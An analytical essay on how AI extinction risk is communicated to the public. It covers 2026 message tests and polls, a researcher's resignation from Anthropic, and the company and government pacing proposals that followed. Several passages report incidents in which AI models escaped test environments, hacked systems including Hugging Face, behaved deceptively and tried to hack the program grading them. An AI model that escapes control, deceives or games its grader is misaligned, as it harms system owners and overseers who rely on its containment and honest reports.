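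*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or chemical weapons. Every story increased concern. The most compelling was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one the researchers had invented rather than based on the news. So a future danger can move people more than a present one, at least when the story includes somebody they can picture, though extinction is harder to picture than a single victim.

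*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how opinions shifted when Soares presented his arguments at Harvard in March 2026. He gave a 13-minute talk based on the book, then took questions from a physicist who raised counterarguments and, later, from the audience. Eighty-nine people answered the same survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

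The event was good at persuading newcomers, but they had chosen to attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the study, and it had no comparison group. People answered straight after hearing him, so the effect may have faded within a week.

These studies measured belief and concern, whereas the tests that ranked extinction last measured what would make people act. People can think extinction likely without treating AI as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI.

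Some of them may have answered the pollster without much thought. Others may believe the danger is real but see nothing they can do about it. The LessWrong essay similarly suggests that people are moved by stories with somebody to rescue, and that if everyone dies there is nobody left to rescue and no role for the listener. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, also recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm. Yudkowsky and Soares's title at least leaves the reader something to prevent, because everyone dies *if* anyone builds it.

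### Putting extinction second

The most useful test for a campaigner came from the American research firm Engagious in the summer of 2026. It played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then turned to catastrophe.

In the first round, in July, the script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. That is a problem for the 2023 statement's approach, which relied entirely on the authority of its signatories.

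Before the second round, in August, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment, hacked into other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

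Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the risk sounded like science fiction, and focus groups are too small to show how a whole country would react. Still, the result fits what Trippenbach and colleagues wrote about *The Day After*. Viewers in 1983 could connect the film to Hiroshima, and by August 2026 people could connect a warning about AI to a real, though far less terrible, event.

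Participants in the first round also supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government testing, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Campaigners who want only these measures may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

Some of the most popular messages are about power. In the Institute for Family Studies' survey for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, American voters read statements by public figures. The two with the highest net agreement criticised AI as a threat to working people that would install "a rich and powerful elite". *UK Compass*, a 2026 study of British voters, found that reining in billionaires' power over technology was the only tested argument that appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform party. Agreeing with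 a statement is much easier than acting on it, but these results suggest that the standard choice between warning about extinction and warning about present harms leaves out an argument with unusually wide appeal.

### What candour requires

If extinction is a poor opening, campaigners who fear it most have to decide whether it would be right to open with something else. Soares thinks it would be dishonest for them to present job loss or water use as their main concern when they really fear that everyone will die. Trippenbach and colleagues see no such problem, and want to begin with harms that people already recognise, then show how these point to a need for wider regulation.

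Whether a campaigner is deceiving people depends largely on what they hide. Someone who pretends to care about a town's water supply in the hope of slowing AI research is deceiving people, but someone who says that chatbots can harm children, believes it, and readily admits to fearing extinction more is not. It is harder to judge a campaigner who says only true things but conceals which danger they are trying to prevent. Suppose a parent signs a petition to make chatbots safer for children. The parent gets what they asked for if the campaign uses the signature to demand safety tests and legal liability, but has good reason to feel misled if the campaign uses it as support for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

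A rule that people should lead with what they fear most would produce few warnings about extinction. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, so most of the others could candidly start with misuse, misinformation or jobs. Being candid also means conveying how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of it would exaggerate by saying that everyone will die, and one who thinks it almost certain would mislead people by speaking only of "serious risks".

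Even MIRI chooses which of its reasons to put first. Yudkowsky's remark about reaching the stars after a nuclear war shows that the distant future matters a lot to him, but the book leads with the deaths of people now alive. This is honest, since he plainly fears those deaths too and has never hidden his hopes for the future. But it shows that one can honestly begin with a reason the audience shares, and a campaigner who sincerely worries about both children and extinction can use the same defence for starting with children.

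Soares's better argument is about policy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, and that governments can later use the same rules against catastrophic risks. As a precedent, the LessWrong essay cites the case of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after Instagram showed her harmful content. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the original problem. But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the pressure could fade after a few age limits and parental controls. None of the measures they list would stop a company from building superintelligence if its models passed the tests.

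Whether that matters depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how soon it could arrive. If governments have decades, regulating chatbots could give them experience and institutions they will need later. That may be too slow if they have only a few years, as Soares fears. Campaigners can win testing and liability rules without mentioning extinction, but they have to explain why a worldwide halt is needed if they want one.

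## The September 2026 resignation that put extinction in the headlines

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. Coxon, then 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the ...". The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026).

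### What the insiders wrote

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he never called either company's safety work fake, but thought it was too weak for the competitive pressure on it. A Wall Street Journal reporter explained in an interview on TPT that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he urged other employees to rethink their work. According to CTech, he suggested that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

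Coxon's most frightening sentence is a claim about what developers believe, and he offered no new evidence that they are right. But within a day, several colleagues confirmed that he had described their beliefs correctly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". A third, Samuel Marks, says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that more senior employees are generally more worried.

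Coxon and Hubinger were both talking about AI that improves itself, rather than the chatbots people already use. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He fears a superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Coxon told CNN the next evening that he too was scared of AI being used to "make itself more intelligent", as Zeteo reports.

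Some of the coverage blurred what these people had said. Axios summarised the researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon had said "end of the decade", about four years away, but Hubinger had said "next decade", which runs to 2036. Marks wrote about extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", the phrase that Sebastian Benthall criticised for leaving the other outcomes undefined. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better safeguards, and wrote that "most people could die". That would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction, yet Semafor reported it under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

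None of the widely quoted posts mentions future generations. "Our lives" and "us all" refer to people now alive, and the deadlines fall within most readers' lifetimes. This is almost exactly the message Scott Alexander recommended in 2022. If the numbers are right, it also doesn't depend on longtermism. Hubinger's estimate is at least ten times the risk per decade that Shulman and Thornley took from Toby Ord. At that level of risk, Shulman and Thornley's proposed $10 billion for AI safety would be worth spending if it removed one five-thousandth of the danger.

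Axios explains that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology nobody has built before. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Most passengers would be alarmed even if that figure only expressed the engineers' uncertainty. But Boeing could base its estimate on records of earlier crashes, and because Hubinger has nothing comparable, his 10% reflects how worried he is but is weak evidence of how often such things happen.

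### Amodei's partial agreement

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CNN on 13 September that "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo quotes him. A day earlier he had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. The essay gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A swarm of them had broken into systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

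Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His example is much less extreme than Coxon's, because people would survive it, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards. He also opens with the benefits of AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. So, like Bostrom, he worries that people could die if AI is developed too slowly as well as too hastily.

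His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

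He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and using the time to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about research, but a weaker answer to the pause letter as a whole, because the Future of Life Institute also wanted time to write rules and set up regulators, and that work could have started without more dangerous models.

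The same day, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI too would admit independent evaluators, according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

The political scientist Dave Karpf was less impressed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and is willing to treat the concern as genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) remarks that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors matter only because a government can punish the bank. That seems right about a voluntary scheme, but Amodei also asks governments to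 impose the same requirement on other companies, which would partly meet the objection.

The other complaint comes from paddo, who says Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and then repeated the reasoning Coxon had resigned over. Coxon had written that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. In Amodei's essay, Anthropic would stay in the race and at first choose its own speed.

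### Why this warning spread

People had been leaving AI companies with similar warnings for years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier exits or collective statements since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with the words "the world is in peril", reached about a million in two days. (His letter later passed 14 million by one count, so the usual comparison makes the difference look bigger than it was.)

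Agreement from people still at the company must have added to the alarm over Coxon's resignation, but it can't be the whole explanation. Earlier resignations met with silence from the company, paddo argues, whereas this time Hubinger and others backed Coxon's claim, so readers no longer had to decide whether to believe one unhappy former employee. But insiders had also backed two earlier public statements that caused far less alarm. Three chief executives signed the extinction statement in 2023, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

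The summer's incidents probably mattered more. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) reports her colleagues' theory that the Hugging Face attack gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. The Engagious dial tests provide some independent support for this, since the incident made warnings of catastrophe more believable in August, before anyone had heard of Coxon.

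Americans were already turning against AI for other reasons. Three weeks before the resignation, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern had kept rising, especially over jobs. In the late-June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. Data centres and electricity bills added to the resentment. People who dislike AI because it might take their jobs may be quicker to share a post about AI causing human extinction.

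Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried out by September. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, which the company published the day Coxon resigned. Superhuman machines are easier to believe in when one has just outdone mathematicians. Lambert adds that fear sells, which is no doubt true, but it sold in 2023 as well, so it doesn't explain the difference.

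Some of the publicity was also planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and he went straight into a round of television interviews. That same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about superintelligence, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world.

Nobody can separate these causes with the available evidence, because they all occurred within about ten weeks. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so a view count doesn't measure persuasion. The thread's reach therefore doesn't refute Trippenbach and colleagues, who predicted that extinction messages would fail to get people to act.

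### What the polls asked

Pollsters soon asked Americans about the threat. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In a Politico poll two weeks earlier, 63% thought that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. These figures look dramatic compared with some earlier polls.

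| When | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Americans | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Before September 2026 | Americans | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | AI is likely to drive humanity extinct | 27% |
| Mid-September 2026 | Americans | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
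| 30 September 2026 (publication) | American adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The rise from 27% to 73% over four months in the last three rows is more likely to come from the wording of the questions than from a change in opinion. The table also shows a fall from 53% to 27% between October and June, and nothing else suggests that Americans became less worried about AI over that winter. "Destroy humanity" can mean the ruin of civilisation, which is easier to imagine than the death of every person. The polls also sampled different groups, with some covering registered voters and others all adults. And a person who thinks AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone could truthfully call extinction unlikely in June and be very concerned in September that it "could potentially" happen.

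News headlines widened the gap. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented a judgement about risk as fear, while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stayed close to what respondents had said.

Repeated questions are much better evidence of change, and the Quinnipiac University Poll asked one in March and September. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The resignation hardly changed people's overall opinion of AI, though it may have changed how they thought about extinction.

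In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so, which is the danger Coxon and Hubinger had warned about. Most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September. CBS asked about that worry by itself instead of asking people to compare it with another.

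The answers on policy were clearer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. About 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while another 47% preferred to slow down. CBS also found more support for slowing than for stopping. Amodei's proposal was therefore closer to the typical American's view than either a ban or full-speed development. But 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so they might not want him in charge of carrying it out.

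### A party divide that began earlier

In 2023, 45% of American conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, the share of liberals had risen to 61%, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Some of that gap existed before Coxon resigned. In the earlier YouGov survey about technology ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, a gap of 9 points. Between 18 and 21 September, after the resignation, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But the later question covered every risk from AI, including lost jobs, and its figures include only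 people who chose the strongest answer, so the two surveys can't be used to measure how much the party divide over extinction grew. A Republican president who champions the industry may have contributed more to the divide than anything posted on X.

The partisan divide is also narrower on what to do. In the survey, 9% of adults opposed independent safety standards. Even if all of them were Republicans, that would be about three in ten Republicans, assuming Republicans make up about 30% of adults.

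The first political reactions crossed party lines. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development before the resignation. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown.

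### Marketing, money and coordination

Critics on the left and in the technology press said the companies were frightening people to look powerful, as others had said in 2023. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

The charge fits Coxon badly. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak out. He still had shares in OpenAI, but his posts were unlikely to raise their value. The charge is harder to judge for those who stayed. Talk of extinction implies that a company's product is extraordinarily powerful, but it also signals to investors that the company has no plan for controlling it, and gives governments a reason to restrict it. In its official statement, Anthropic made the conventional claim that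 it has some of the industry's strongest safeguards, which is more what one would expect from a marketing department. Axios also reports that dozens of people at these companies had sounded increasingly scared in private conversations with its reporters over several months. That is fairly good evidence that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

Lambert, for one, thinks they are wrong. In Interconnects he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and worries instead about AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons. He still vouches for Coxon's good intentions. He attributes the alarm to a "religious energy" among employees of the leading companies, Anthropic above all, which he thinks distorts their forecasts. He also expects self-improvement to be "lossy", with AI speeding up some parts of research enormously but running into human bottlenecks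 and its own weaknesses in others. A commenter replied that the Hugging Face attack had shown a substantial loss of control without any self-improvement. Both could be right, since a model can escape a test without being on the way to superintelligence.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation. In his title, he accepts what they say and treats the 10% as something the company is doing to everyone else. Extinction warnings from inside the industry have always invited this response, but hardly anyone had made it so bluntly in 2023.

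Others looked for an organised campaign behind the publicity, which Torres credited to "TESCREAL folks". There is evidence of coordination. A newspaper had an exclusive, three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes, and Lambert suspects that Coxon had told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread it. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and normal practice. I think the evidence supports little beyond that.

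A planned launch can explain how the thread spread in its first hour, but not why millions of strangers kept sharing it for a week or why Hubinger agreed with it.

There is less evidence about money. Some critics traced the publicity to fellowships for AI safety advocates, much as Politico had traced advisers' salaries to Open Philanthropy in 2023. paddo considers these claims weaker than the ones about timing, and notes that nobody has answered them. They deserve an answer, because readers are entitled to know who pays the people urging them to be afraid. Readers are also entitled to know whether anyone paid for the online attacks on Coxon and his supporters, which remains unclear. The most prominent attacks on the wider movement came from government officials, who made them under their own names.

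### Effective altruism as a political target

In mid-September the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collects other attacks on the movement. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the American military into submission. Hegseth's complaint was about who controls military technology and had little to do with whether AI could kill everyone.

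Forlini suggests that the administration wanted to discredit public anxiety before it turned into laws. Officials feared that a slowdown would help China and bring down a stock market that depended heavily on AI companies. Effective altruism made a convenient opponent. Its members have tended to take jobs at the leading AI companies, and in a 2024 survey 70% of them leaned left, about 69% were men and their average age was 32. Some critics of the administration called the attacks a distraction from growing concern about AI, reversing the old distraction claim.

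Torres and the Pentagon thus attacked the people behind the warning for opposite reasons. Torres wants a moratorium on AI research, while the Pentagon wants the United States to be "AI DOMINANT". Neither attack is evidence about whether a self-improving AI would escape control.

Forlini also suggests that the campaign may have backfired, because hostility to AI seemed to grow after it began, and cites Politico's 63% figure. That figure can't support the claim, because news outlets were already reporting it on 16 September, within days of the Pentagon's post, and it comes without an earlier result for comparison.

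Lambert fears that the quarrel will push everyone to extremes. People who want faster AI may now dismiss every safety measure as the delusion of "doomers", which leaves little room for those who worry about cyberattacks but not about extinction. Officials had plainly begun to polarize by late September, but the public had not yet done so, judging by the 86% who wanted safety standards.

### What governments and companies proposed

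A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's warning left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Sanders, however, proposed banning superintelligence and invited fellow senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, according to Common Dreams. He spoke of "grave harm", a term that includes much besides extinction.

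A leaked draft bill made Anthropic's ideas about legislation public in October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks extinction from AI is a serious danger, was disappointed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judges the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, an existing proposal. He was also unsure the bill was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. By then Anthropic had filed for its share offering.

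Amodei followed with a second essay in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei still asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

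Most of this list would appeal to someone who has never worried about extinction. Audits can catch a biased model or one that helps with fraud, and Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped to win such rules by talking about children and jobs. But the speed limit makes sense mainly as a response to the danger that Hubinger described, and a campaign about chatbots would have had no reason to ask for it. So there now seems to be a policy specific to the extinction warnings, and it is more moderate than the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

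It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei's first essay appeared four days after the resignation, but he attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, and employees had already asked for pacing in their July letter. The thread may only have made him act sooner. It may also have made the subject harder for politicians to avoid, but that doesn't mean it matters to voters. Few voters ranked AI among their top issues in June, and concern about survival in a poll on AI is weak evidence that this has changed.

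In early December these were all still proposals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was seeking rules to suit itself. That suspicion is reasonable for audits and risk assessments, which large companies can more easily afford. It is less convincing for the speed limit, because a compulsory wait most disadvantages the company with the strongest model, which in the autumn of 2026 was often Anthropic.
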